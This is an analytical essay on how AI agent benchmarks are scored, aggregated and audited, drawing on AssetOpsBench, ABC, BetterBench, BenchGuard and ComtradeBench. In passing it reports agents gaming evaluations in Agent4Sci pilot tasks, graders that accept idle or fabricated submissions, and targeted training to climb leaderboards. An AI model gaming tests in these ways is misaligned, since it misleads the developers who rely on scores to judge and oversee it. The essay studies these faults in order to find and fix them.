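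### Eleven scenarios and a ceiling

Public scores separated the teams poorly. The 20 teams in the planning track had only eight distinct positive scores, and four teams tied for first at 72.73. The 13 execution teams had five distinct scores.

A score of 72.73 is 8 passes out of 11, and the results by question suggest why no team did better. In the public phase, three work-order questions had completion rates of 0%, 0% and 0.8% over about 240 runs each. In the hidden phase, four questions had no completed runs, so the practical maximum was 7 out of 11, or 63.64. A question that every team fails adds nothing to the spread of scores, so its effective weight is zero. Each phase had 11 questions, but only about eight in the public phase and seven in the hidden phase could affect the ranking.

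There were so few scenarios that passing one more added between 1.09 points (hidden planning) and 3.27 points (public execution) to the final score. The winning margin was about a fifth of the smaller amount, so correcting t-match would not have made the result trustworthy.

The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in planning and −0.13 in execution (*n* = 13, *p* = 0.71). The execution data failed to reveal a relation, but this is weak evidence that none exists. With 13 teams, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the true relation could be moderately positive. Patel and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance.

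Two features of the competition would have hidden any relation. The public scores took only five distinct values, so many teams tied. The organisers also selected each team's best public submission, so part of a high public score was probably luck, which does not carry over to new scenarios. Some individual scores changed a lot. Smart Maintenance Crew fell from 72.73 to 45.45 in execution, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. These are changes of two or three scenarios out of 11, which isn't very surprising even for a system whose ability stays the same.

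### Why checking each component misses the fault

A public score of 72.73 is a correct percentage and a t-match of 0.45 is a correct fraction, so the mismatch in scale appears only when someone adds them.

Recalculating the final scores would not expose the scale mismatch either. The organisers' code followed their formula, so the recalculation above reproduces 57.002 and 56.775 exactly. A reviewer needs to compare the components by multiplying each weight by the range of its component. This gives 60 for public scores, 30 for hidden scores and 0.1 for t-match, whereas the weights imply 60, 30 and 10. The check takes a minute and requires no submissions.

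Scores with the same range are not necessarily comparable, because they can measure different things. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice questions. One extracts the answer from the model's written reply, and the other takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Both methods produce percentages, so their scores would pass a check of ranges. But a composite that used one method for some tasks and the other for the rest would rank models partly by how well each method suited them.

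### Putting components on one scale

The simplest repair for AssetOpsBench is to multiply t-match by 100, since everyone knows its limits in advance. Many metrics have no natural limits. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, has to combine metrics such as prediction error, where lower is better, with others where higher is better. It first reverses the sign where necessary. It then applies min-max normalisation, which gives the best model in each competition 1, the worst 0 and the others proportionate scores in between:

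normalised score = (*x* − min) / (max − min).

Because the limits come from the entrants, a new entrant can change the order of the others. Here is an invented example with library agents, scored from 0 to 100 on both components and weighted 70% and 30%:

| Agent | Database | Messages | Composite without D | Composite with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 0.800 | 0.925 |
| B | 77 | 80 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
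| C | 60 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| D | 65 | 0 | – | 0.175 |

B leads until D enters with a message score of 0. D is not close to first place, but its score widens the message scale, so B's 20-point advantage over A in messages shrinks from two-thirds of the scale to a quarter. A then takes the lead. Developers can avoid this by setting the scale's limits beforehand.

Standardisation subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so all components have the same spread. It depends on the entrants in the same way, and extreme scores can strongly affect the composite. Paruolo and colleagues add that it works less well with very skewed scores and makes successive editions hard to compare if the averages and spreads change.

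Min-max scaling and standardisation can also give a weak component too much influence. The four t-match values for the top two teams lie between 0.35 and 0.46. Multiplying them by 100 leaves them close together, whereas min-max could stretch a gap of that size over most of the scale. Whether this would improve the ranking depends on what t-match measures. It had little or no correlation with public scores (−0.01 in planning and −0.22 in execution), so it might measure a separate skill or be mostly noise. If it was mostly noise, the scale error helped the ranking by limiting t-match's influence.

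### Counting wins or multiplying scores

Ranking teams on each component removes the problem of units. An organiser can compare two teams and give each component's full weight to whichever did better. WaterLevel did better on all of planning (weight 0.40) and on the hidden part of execution (weight 0.18), so it scores 0.58 against 0.42 for Smart Maintenance Crew, whatever the scale of t-match.

Ranks also discard the size of each difference. In that comparison, WaterLevel led by 1.3 points in public planning and received the full weight of 0.24, the same as it would have received for a lead of 50 points. If the two teams had tied there and split the weight, Smart Maintenance Crew would have won by 0.54 to 0.46.

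*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares four aggregation rules by how much targeted training a model would need to climb a leaderboard. Mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks, was harder to exploit than rules such as averaging. It did not remove the incentive for targeted training, because a model already near the top might need to improve on only a few well-chosen tasks.

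*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses Elo ratings. Every model starts at 1500, and each comparison on a benchmark changes the two models' ratings by an amount that depends on the benchmark's weight and on how far the result differs from the result expected from their ratings. This avoids averaging raw scores that cluster between 0.5 and 0.8 on one benchmark and run from 0.4 to 0.99 on another. But a model's rating depends only on the benchmarks it attempted, so a developer might gain by skipping an unfavourable one.

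Another option is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying every team's t-match by 100 then multiplies every track score by 100^0.1, or about 1.58, so the ranking does not change. Using this method throughout the AssetOpsBench formula gives WaterLevel 38.2 and Smart Maintenance Crew 37.4.

However, a geometric mean favours balanced scores, because it makes a low score in one component harder to offset with a high score in another. This helps WaterLevel, whose public and hidden scores are closer together. A single zero also makes the whole score zero. The OECD recommends choosing between methods partly by asking whether a high score in one dimension should compensate for a low score in another. For maintenance agents, an organiser could reasonably say that good performance on familiar scenarios should not make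 up for failure on new ones.

### Publishing a sensitivity analysis

Every method of combining scores on different scales involves a judgement, so readers need to know whether the ranking depends on it. The OECD's checklist for composite indicators includes normalising the components and then testing how other normalisation methods, weights and aggregation rules would affect the results. It also recommends reporting the plausible range of each country's rank, not just one position.

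*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use tools in long financial tasks, reports a test of this kind. The benchmark ranks 13 models by the average of nine normalised metrics. Its developers dropped each metric in turn, gave equal weight to the judge-scored and rule-scored groups of metrics, and replaced the average with a median. Kendall's τ with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, and the top three models stayed the same. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a τ of 0.974 means one pair changed order.

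That compares well with the 0.61 for AssetOpsBench, but dropping one of nine metrics is a much smaller change than giving one of two tracks a weight of zero.

Dropping a component to test a ranking's stability can also give false reassurance. Removing t-match from the AssetOpsBench formula changes the winning margin only from 0.227 to 0.230, because t-match had almost no effective weight. Developers therefore need to report effective weights alongside such a test, so that readers can tell a robust ranking from one that held only because the dropped component was inert.

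Chance variation needs a separate analysis. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for confidence intervals on ranks, derived from statistical tests between models. The method covers a single benchmark, and the paper leaves combining several to future work. For AssetOpsBench, any reasonable interval would probably include both first and second place for each of the two leading teams, so a shared prize would have been easier to defend than ranking either team first.

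### The case for fixed weights, and against

If organisers announce the weights in advance, teams know where to direct their effort, and the organisers cannot pick a winner by choosing a formula afterwards. That would have been easy here, because several defensible formulas put WaterLevel first and others put Smart Maintenance Crew first. The OECD adds that constant weights make sense when the purpose is to follow changes over time. If a benchmark revised its weights every year, a higher score could come from a better agent or from the change in weights.

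Developers choose fixed weights before they know how the scores will vary, and a component may turn out to be saturated or nearly identical to another. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks instead of models, therefore calculates its weights from the data using CRITIC, a method that gives less weight to components that vary little or duplicate others. In a test that added random noise to the scores, the ranking stayed more stable with CRITIC weights than with equal weights at most noise levels.

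Stability is a poor reason to set weights from the data, though. Suppose nearly all library agents protect readers' private records and a few leak them. A method that weights measures by how much they vary might give privacy little weight just because most agents do well on it, even though a library would care more about privacy than courtesy. Data-driven weights also change with the entrants, so teams can't know beforehand how much each measure will count. The OECD accepts that weights should change when priorities do, but that is a decision for people to make and explain.

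Organisers can test the weights before they have real results by running the formula on a few invented teams, including two that differ only in t-match. If one has a perfect t-match of 1, the other has 0, and their final scores differ by 0.1 instead of 10, the organisers can correct the units before any team stands to gain or lose from the change. Once the results are out, even a simple correction of units can change who wins, and it is better to publish both the original and corrected rankings than to quietly replace the original.

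## Applying a checklist to a finished benchmark

Most of the evidence about how well these checklists work comes from people who applied them after a benchmark's release. This is convenient because the code, the paper and often the results are already public, but the meaning of a satisfied item depends on who assessed it. For example, an item might require the library's grader to accept every valid date format. When outsiders tick it, they have found support for it in the code or the paper, or at least no evidence against it. The library's developers know the grader better than any outsider, but they are assessing their own work. An auditor of disclosure gives full marks if the paper explains how the grader treats dates, even if the paper says that the grader rejects half of them.

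### ABC's results for ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues started from 78 benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had reported between January 2024 and March 2025. They narrowed these to 17 popular agentic benchmarks, used the 17 to develop ABC, and then assessed ten of them. The ten are all open-source and cover a range of abilities and scoring methods. A benchmark received one point for each item it satisfied, and its score for each part of ABC was the average over the items that applied. The researchers then ran experiments to confirm the faults they had found and measure their effects. They report that seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting.

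Those tallies match the published item scores only if a benchmark counts as faulty when it fails even one item. The table shows the points each benchmark earned out of those available. Three of the benchmarks are new here: Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, and GAIA consists of questions for general assistants.

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
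|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | 9 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 12 of 13 |
| GAIA | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
| τ-bench | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
| BIRD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
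| KernelBench | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 13 |

The totals are a poor guide to how serious the faults are. MLE-bench is among the seven with task-validity faults only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer earned 8 of 10 for task validity, even though an agent could score 100% without solving anything. GAIA earned only 6, losing points for less serious faults: unstated tool versions, unstated rate limits, no standard way of handling errors and no oracle solver.

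The experiments are more informative, but they cover only some of the faults. Together, the ten benchmarks failed 39 items on task and outcome validity, and Zhu and colleagues report a measured effect for about a third of these, on a generous count. For many of the others, they warn that the omission "may lead to incorrect evaluations", which is reasonable but doesn't establish that the scorer gave a wrong verdict.

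A satisfied item can also rest on weak evidence. The ten benchmarks earned 21 points for outcome validity, and the stated reason for 12 of them is a passage in the benchmark's own paper. For example, the reviewers gave WebArena the point for evidence about its judge (O.c.1) because an appendix to its paper evaluates the judge's accuracy. Yet they also list as a finding that WebArena never validated the judge's accuracy or consistency. The finding is too strong if the appendix does measure accuracy, and the point was too generous if the appendix doesn't also measure self-consistency, since the item requires evidence of both accuracy and self-consistency.

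T.10, on exploitable vulnerabilities, was also applied unevenly. WebArena lost the point because an agent that does nothing could pass 4.4% of its tasks, but τ-bench kept the point even though such an agent passed 38% of its airline tasks.

### How the reporting items were scored

Some reporting points depended on whether the reviewers had found flaws. Cybench earned three of its nine reporting points because the reviewers had identified no flaws for its developers to discuss, measure or warn about. If someone later finds a flaw in Cybench, those three points will have been wrong when the reviewers awarded them.

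Zhu and colleagues write that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. But by their item scores, only four of the ten lacked a discussion of possible flaws (R.8). The 80% probably comes from the eight that lacked guidance on interpreting results given such flaws (R.11). Nine reported no result for a trivial agent (R.13), although running one is among the easiest checks in ABC.

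As an example of a full score, Zhu and colleagues rewrote BIRD's report to satisfy all 13 reporting items. The new leaderboard gives every system a range of possible ranks. The top system's range is 1st to 13th, which readers could not have inferred from the original list.

But the rewritten report also shows that a poor estimate can satisfy an item. For R.9, which requires quantifying the effect of flaws, Zhu and colleagues used their correction for wrong answer keys, which turns a reported score of zero into 11.65%. In the same report, they give an idle agent's score as 0% and treat this as confirmation that the scorer is rigorous. The correction would put that agent's true success rate at 11.65%, even though it never writes a query.

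### Testing a checklist on the cases that shaped it

ABC's results for these ten benchmarks don't show how well it would work on others, because its developers had studied all ten while writing it. For five of the six main faults they list, the benchmark violates an item that they based partly on a failure in that benchmark. For example, KernelBench violates the items on edge cases and input variety in fuzz testing (O.e.1 and O.e.2), both of which are based partly on its failures.

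OSWorld is the exception. Its dependence on live web pages violates T.6, an item that Zhu and colleagues trace to work on BIRD. The lesson from BIRD does seem to fit a fault in OSWorld, but OSWorld was also in the original set of 17, so even this isn't a clean test.

The faults are real whatever inspired the checklist items, since the idle agent does pass τ-bench's tasks, but they are a poor basis for estimating the share of faults that ABC detects. A fair test would freeze ABC's wording and have reviewers who had no part in writing it apply it to benchmarks released after March 2025. Somebody else would then look for faults by other means, such as marking outputs by hand, and count how many the reviewers had missed. We don't know whether the result would be much worse than the published assessment suggests.

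The selection also limits how well the tallies represent the field. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and point out that they covered only one period. Popular benchmarks may be better than most because many people have used them, or they may look worse because more people have searched them for faults.

### Would two reviewers agree?

Reuel and colleagues took more care to address differences between reviewers. They assessed 16 benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and 8 for other AI systems. Three of the researchers first scored the same benchmark independently and used their disagreements to clarify the scoring guide. At least two people then scored each benchmark independently on every criterion and agreed on a final score. A third person was available to settle disputes but never had to.

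Each criterion was worth 15 points if fully met, 10 if partly met, 5 if the developers mentioned it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues found large differences in quality among the benchmarks. Most didn't report the statistical significance of their results, and most didn't make those results easy to replicate.

No pair needed the third reviewer, so every pair could settle its differences, but this doesn't show how many differences there were. Two reviewers might disagree on 20 of the 46 criteria and resolve all 20 through discussion. To measure agreement, one would have to compare the scores they gave before talking, for example by computing a kappa for each criterion. Criteria with a low kappa would need clearer wording.

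Zhu and colleagues do not report inter-rater agreement for ABC. They give no error bars because, they say, their results are deterministic and rest on a single, fixed set of manual annotations. That addresses variation between runs of their software, but a different reviewer might have annotated the items differently, and a few changes would alter the main results. One more point would clear MLE-bench of task-validity faults. One more point each for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld would reduce the number of benchmarks with outcome-validity faults from seven to five.

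Reuel and colleagues regard an average of 10 as reasonably good, because it means that a benchmark at least partly meets all the criteria "on average". An average of 10 across the 14 design criteria takes 140 points, but a benchmark could get there with the full 15 points on nine criteria, 5 points on a tenth and zero on the other four. Those four could be the choice of metric, the metric's floor and ceiling, sensitivity to changes in the input, and validated automatic evaluation, so a benchmark could count as reasonably good in design without any evidence that its scorer worked.

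A strength of BetterBench's assessment is that it can be corrected. Reuel and colleagues publish the scores on a website where developers can dispute them or report that they have fixed a problem. Scores in a paper are harder to update when a benchmark changes.

### Developers who assess their own work

The organisers of the AssetOpsBench competition compared their set-up with the ten requirements of the Agent-Eval Checklist. Patel and colleagues report that it fully met six, partly met two and did not meet two. The six include isolating the agent from the evaluator, keeping the answers secret, rotating the test questions and preventing tampering. The two partly met requirements were cleaning the judge's input, which the organisers had not tested against hostile inputs, and a read-only file system, which they had not explicitly documented. They say that both unmet requirements concern the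 robustness of the evaluation, and that one of these failures is the mismatch of scales in the ranking formula.

The checklist appeared after the competition had ended, so the organisers couldn't have built the system to satisfy it. That counts in their favour on the six requirements they met. They also disclosed an error, even though correcting it puts a different team first.

Patel and colleagues say the checklist "independently validates" most of their infrastructure. The checklist was independent, but they decided themselves whether they met it, and at least one of those decisions looks generous.

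The organisers say that they rotated the test questions, and they describe the hidden phase as 11 new scenarios from "unseen asset classes". Nine of the 11 hidden questions name a piece of equipment, and eight of those nine name equipment that also appears in the public-phase questions. One public question asks for all the events of a certain chiller in June 2020, grouped by type. Its hidden counterpart asks for the same chiller's events in the first week of June 2020. On the organisers' own measure of sentence similarity, where 1 means practically identical, that pair scores 0.984 and all 11 pairs average 0.830.

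The organisers can reply that teams never saw either set of questions, so nobody could memorise them, and that they wanted to test new wordings of related tasks. This design is sensible, but whether it satisfies a requirement to rotate questions depends on how different the new questions must be.

The second self-assessment is the appendix on ABC in *Automating ML for Science*. The paper's testbed, Agent4Sci, contains 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks. The developers had evidence that an outside reviewer would struggle to get. They admitted a task only after reproducing the published result of its best existing model, and two reviewers independently rechecked every task. For three benchmarks, they had to add a training procedure that the original release lacked. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues accepted that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were solvable because each came with a real fix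 from GitHub.

Agent4Sci also had a pilot, in which agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, so the researchers separated the work, the scoring and the search for misconduct. In the final experiments, their auditing agent flagged no runs. They repeated the audit on half of each agent's runs with three different auditing agents, and all the verdicts agreed.

This is much better evidence than a developer's assurance. But all the repeated verdicts were "no misconduct", so their agreement doesn't show that the auditors would agree about a doubtful case. The auditors did flag every known case of cheating from the pilot. If there were five such cases, one for each gamed task, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. The known cases may also have been easy to spot, since somebody had already noticed them.

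### Did the checklist flag the scale error?

Patel and colleagues make the stronger claim in their abstract that the checklist "flags precisely the scorer-robustness gaps we surface", and they later call their comparison an empirical validation of the checklist's value.

The organisers describe finding the mismatch through their own analysis of the scores. They then looked for where it fit on a list of ten requirements. This doesn't show that the checklist can flag the fault. For that, somebody would have to start from the requirement and find the fault without already knowing about it.

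Matching a known fault to a requirement is easy when the requirement is as broad as "scoring robustness". If the organisers had found, instead of the mismatch of scales, that their judge wrongly gave zero to every run on one question, they could have filed that under scoring robustness too. The four-way tie at the top of the public planning leaderboard would also fit there, as would the lack of any visible relation between public and hidden execution scores. If nearly any fault in a scorer would have matched, the match is almost no evidence about whether the checklist helps people find faults.

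"Precisely" would be justified if organisers had to meet the requirement by taking a step that exposes this particular error, such as multiplying each weight by the range of its component. Patel and colleagues mention no such step in their discussion of the checklist.

The main discussion in their paper describes the scorer's robustness as a gap, while an appendix on related competitions includes "scoring auditability" among the requirements that the infrastructure satisfied. Both statements can be true, because the records were good enough for the organisers to recalculate every final score, but the scoring formula was wrong. An organiser who checked only for auditability would have published the same winner.

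### Would a check before release have caught it?

Patel and colleagues say that auditing the scorer before deployment would have caught the error before they published the results. They urge future organisers to require the checklist before publication rather than use it as an audit afterwards.

I expect a competent audit to find the mismatch, because it is easy to see once someone compares the ranges. But an auditor who checked only that the code followed the formula would have missed it, and ABC has no item that covers it. To credit the Agent-Eval Checklist rather than the auditor, we would need evidence that it leads people to compare the ranges.

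The best evidence would be a dated record from another competition, showing that its organisers worked through the checklist, found a scoring error and corrected it before any results existed. The closest case is the repair of CVE-Bench, where unusual results in pilot runs exposed a shortcut in the grader. But the people who repaired CVE-Bench had also built it and written ABC, so their success may owe more to their own knowledge than to the checklist.

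An experiment could separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of simply looking for scoring mistakes. Researchers could give the pre-release AssetOpsBench documents, including the formula and some sample component scores, to 40 reviewers who don't know about the mismatch. Twenty would use the checklist, and the other twenty would get the same amount of time and only an instruction to look for scoring mistakes. If 14 of the first group and 6 of the second found the mismatch, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 68. That would be good evidence that the checklist helps. If both groups found it equally often, the benefit would come from looking for mistakes, and a one-line reminder to do so would work as well as the checklist.

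The reviewers should also receive some sound formulas. Otherwise a checklist that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success.

An easier safeguard may be to publish the composite score's formula and the range of every component at the start. Patel and colleagues remark that participants often can't see the implementation choices behind such a score. Competitors have an obvious motive to check the formula and ranges, and 149 teams had registered for this competition.

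### Audits of what a paper discloses

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audit that kind of disclosure in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They began the audit after finding two reported SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The scores came from different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

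They examined 12 papers, of which eight introduced agent benchmarks and four introduced older tests without agents, such as GSM8K. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields:

- the identity of the benchmark, including its version and grader
- the scaffold and environment
- the model's settings
- the cost of the runs
- a breakdown of failures

The score was the average of the applicable fields. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older tests 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. None identified its software environment by a fingerprint of the contents, so someone following the same instructions a year later may get different software.

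The field on scaffolds, which doesn't apply to the older tests, raises the agent papers' average in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, although they suggest it does the opposite. The agent papers average 0.44 in that field, which is above their overall average, and they would average 0.36 without it. The gap between the agent papers and the older tests comes mainly from the other fields, particularly cost and identity.

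A low score can also reflect how much of a paper the auditor could read. Web versions of the MLE-bench and OSWorld papers failed to load properly, so the auditor scored both from their abstracts and code repositories. Each received 0.30, including zero for a breakdown of failures. Zhu and colleagues gave MLE-bench 12 of 13 points for reporting, the best result among the ten benchmarks they assessed. The two assessments use different questions, so their scores can differ, but a zero based only on an abstract and a repository is weak evidence that developers failed to disclose something.

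One auditor scored every paper once, and the results show why a second would help. Under the written rules, a paper gets full marks for the model's settings if it names the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The SWE-bench paper names both, but it received 0.5 because it doesn't name the software that ran its open model. The paper on AgentBench, a collection of eight environments for agents, has the same omission and received 1. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge such borderline calls, describe the audit as a pilot, and recommend repeating it with more papers and a second auditor.

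They also state clearly that disclosure doesn't establish quality, since a paper could score 1 in every field and still describe a suspect experiment, such as one with the wrong baseline or a contaminated training set. Researchers may also run a careful evaluation and forget to write down the details. The auditor found no false statements in the 12 papers, but reading papers and repositories would rarely expose one.

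AgentBench shows that full marks can be weak evidence of a good scorer. It earned 1 for identity partly because it states how it combines scores from its eight environments. It weights each environment by the reciprocal of the tested models' average score there. If models average 40 in one environment and 2 in another, the weights are 1/40 and 1/2, so a gain of one point in the second counts 20 times as much. This could sensibly stop easy environments from dominating, or it could let a few lucky successes in the hardest one decide the ranking. The audit gives the same mark in either case, but a reader can work out which it is because AgentBench publishes the rule.

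The field on failures may be the most useful for finding faulty graders. Full marks require named categories with a count for each, and the suggested categories include environment errors and grader timeouts. Suppose the library's developers report 60 failures, of which 15 are grader timeouts. Readers would see that a quarter of the failures might not be the agent's fault, and would know which runs to regrade.

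## Audits that run the scorer, and how audits go wrong

A reviewer who scores a benchmark against a checklist by reading its paper learns mostly what the developers noticed and wrote down. An auditor can learn more by comparing the parts of a task, because an instruction and a grader that contradict each other cannot both be right. A more direct method is to run the scorer on outputs whose correct verdicts the auditor already knows. Either method can expose undisclosed faults, but a bug in the audit can make a broken scorer look sound.

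### Comparing the parts of a task

When an agent works in software, its task usually has an instruction, a reference solution (the developers' own program), an evaluation script that grades the output, and an environment of files and software. A reviewer who reads these parts separately can miss a conflict between them, because each can look sensible on its own. ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, had a task whose instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The evaluation script looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

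Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model all four parts and asks it to find contradictions. The model works through six steps:

1. Identify the output that the instruction requires.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the evaluation script, checking that it measures what the instruction asks for, accepts every valid format and has sensible tolerances.
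4. Look for missing or contradictory information in the instruction, ignoring anything an agent could discover by opening the files, such as a column name.
5. Check the environment for wrong file paths, missing software and unavailable resources.
6. Merge findings that a single fix would resolve, split those that need separate fixes, and report the rest.

Each finding cites the lines at fault and includes the model's own confidence that the defect is real. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence figures are not calibrated, so an expert still has to check the findings. They sort defects into four categories:

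| Category | Typical defect | Confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench | Experts' issues in BIXBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference solution uses the wrong method or data | 4 | 3 |
| Evaluation | The script checks something the instruction did not ask for | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction | The instruction omits a requirement or contradicts another part | 7 | 21 |
| Environment | Software or files are missing | 0 | 0 |

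The developers of ScienceAgentBench and nine subject experts had already reviewed its 102 tasks in several rounds. BenchGuard still found 12 defects, and the developers confirmed them all. In one, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another. In the five comparisons that Tu and colleagues report, repairs raised four scores by at most 2.0 points and lowered one by 1.9.

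### Why the 12 defects cannot measure recall

Recall is the share of real defects that an audit finds. Calculating it requires a list of defects compiled independently of the audit, but BenchGuard's own audits produced the list of 12. Suppose ScienceAgentBench has 40 defects. An audit that found 12 would have a recall of 30%, but anyone who repeated it and compared the results with those 12 would get a figure near 100%. The five models that Tu and colleagues tested together recovered all 12 when they also saw programs written by agents, but the researchers acknowledge that this is not an independent measure of recall.

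BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. For 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 93%), at least one of the five models identified the issue exactly. The best single model identified 13 (54.2%). Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

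However, none of the 24 issues was a fault in an evaluation script, such as a rule that passes an empty answer, so the 83.3% is weak evidence of how well BenchGuard finds faulty graders. Unstated requirements also affect scores. One reference solution adjusted for sex although the instruction never mentioned it, so a reasonable analysis without that adjustment could reach a different number and fail.

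The figure also depends on which language model judged whether findings matched issues. With two other models as the judge, there were 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20. Tu and colleagues checked the matches behind the 83.3% by hand and found no mistakes.

The $14.38 doesn't include the human work. Of the five models' 383 findings, 272 didn't match any of the experts' issues, even partly. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong. These 24 described problems in five tasks that the experts had left unchanged, so the experts' list was probably incomplete too. Two of the five problems concern grading. One script removes the minus sign from an answer, and another task reverses the limits of a numerical range. If the code applies that range literally, no answer can pass. Nobody has confirmed these defects, but they are better evidence than the 83.3% figure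 that comparing the parts of a task can expose a faulty grader.

Independent lists of a benchmark's defects are rare. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that the experts who could compile one are usually the people who built the benchmark and overlooked the defects. The paper's auditing tool reads a task's files and, in one mode, recordings of agents' runs. Wang and colleagues tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work whose maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing the audit. They counted 21 issues in those fixes, excluding some routine ones. The tool identified 14 exactly (67%) and another 3 in part. The result is respectable, but maintainers fix the faults they have noticed, and those are probably easier to find than the rest.

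The same tool, reading only task files, reported a major issue in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate of real defects could be well below that. On Terminal-Bench 2, reviewers examined 11 findings that the maintainers' fixes had not covered and fully upheld 8. Wang and colleagues also report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified by nearly 10%. Scores would rise if the flagged tasks were broken, but also if the tool tends to flag hard tasks.

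### A probe set for a numeric grader

Running the scorer avoids some of these problems, because the auditor chooses the outputs and knows what should happen to each. Suppose the library benchmark asks, "How much did the library collect in fines last year, in pounds? Give one figure." The key is 1250. An auditor writes nine replies and runs them through four graders:

- Grader A passes only the exact text "1250".
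- Grader B deletes commas and passes any reply that contains "1250".
- Grader C deletes commas, reads the last number without its sign, and allows an error of 1%.
- Grader D deletes commas and passes any reply that the key contains, because its programmer wrote the comparison backwards.

Bold type marks the wrong verdicts.

| Reply | Correct verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
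| 1,250 | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| £1,250.00 | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** |
| The library collected £1,250. | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** |
| 1251 | fail | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |
| −1250 | fail | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| 12500 | fail | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
| (empty) | fail | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
| 1,150, 1,250 or 1,350 | fail | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |

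Graders A, B and D each make three mistakes, so they can be told apart only by their individual verdicts. A rejects correct answers because of how they are written, which breaches ABC's items on equivalent expressions and redundant words. B accepts 12500 because it matches parts of numbers, and it accepts the list because it rewards guessing. C allows too wide a tolerance and ignores the sign. D wrongly passes only the empty reply.

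Scorer C is right to reject the list, but does so only because it takes the last number, 1,350, as the answer. It would have accepted the same list with 1,250 at the end. A better test set would include the list in several orders.

An auditor can't detect a wrong answer key from the replies alone. If the library really collected £1,520, only its records would show that the key is wrong. For programs, the auditor also has to be sure that the task allows the test input. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) objects that an earlier large-scale audit, which found faulty submissions that had passed official tests, did not certify its findings. It proposes the legality of the input as a certificate. If the library's fines program crashes on a book that was returned before anyone borrowed it, the crash is evidence of a fault only if the task allows such dates.

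Testing more replies would not reveal a weighting error, because the grader grades each reply before the scorer applies any weights. Every cell in the table stays the same whether these answers count for 70% of the composite or 0.7%. Finding that error requires the earlier method of running invented teams through the formula.

### Prepared submissions to real scorers

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a probe like this on ComtradeBench, a benchmark that members of the same team had built. Its agents fetch trade records from a mock data service, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a log of their work. The published scores had looked suspicious because two leading models tied at 97.5 out of 100 and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

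The researchers prepared three submissions with identical logs and consistent descriptions of the data. They scored each with the benchmark's scorer and with F1, which measures how closely the submitted records match the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Submission | Benchmark's scorer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

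The scorer checked the form of a submission and the agent's account of it, but never checked whether the records were true. In a related probe, giving correct records a contradictory description lowered the score by 0.398, while inventing the records did not lower it.

The faulty scorer had also affected the team's research. The team had preregistered a test of whether steadily worsening conditions harm agents more than constant ones. Under the original scorer, the result for GPT-5 counted as confirmation (*p* = 0.034), but the records GPT-5 submitted were equally correct in both conditions.

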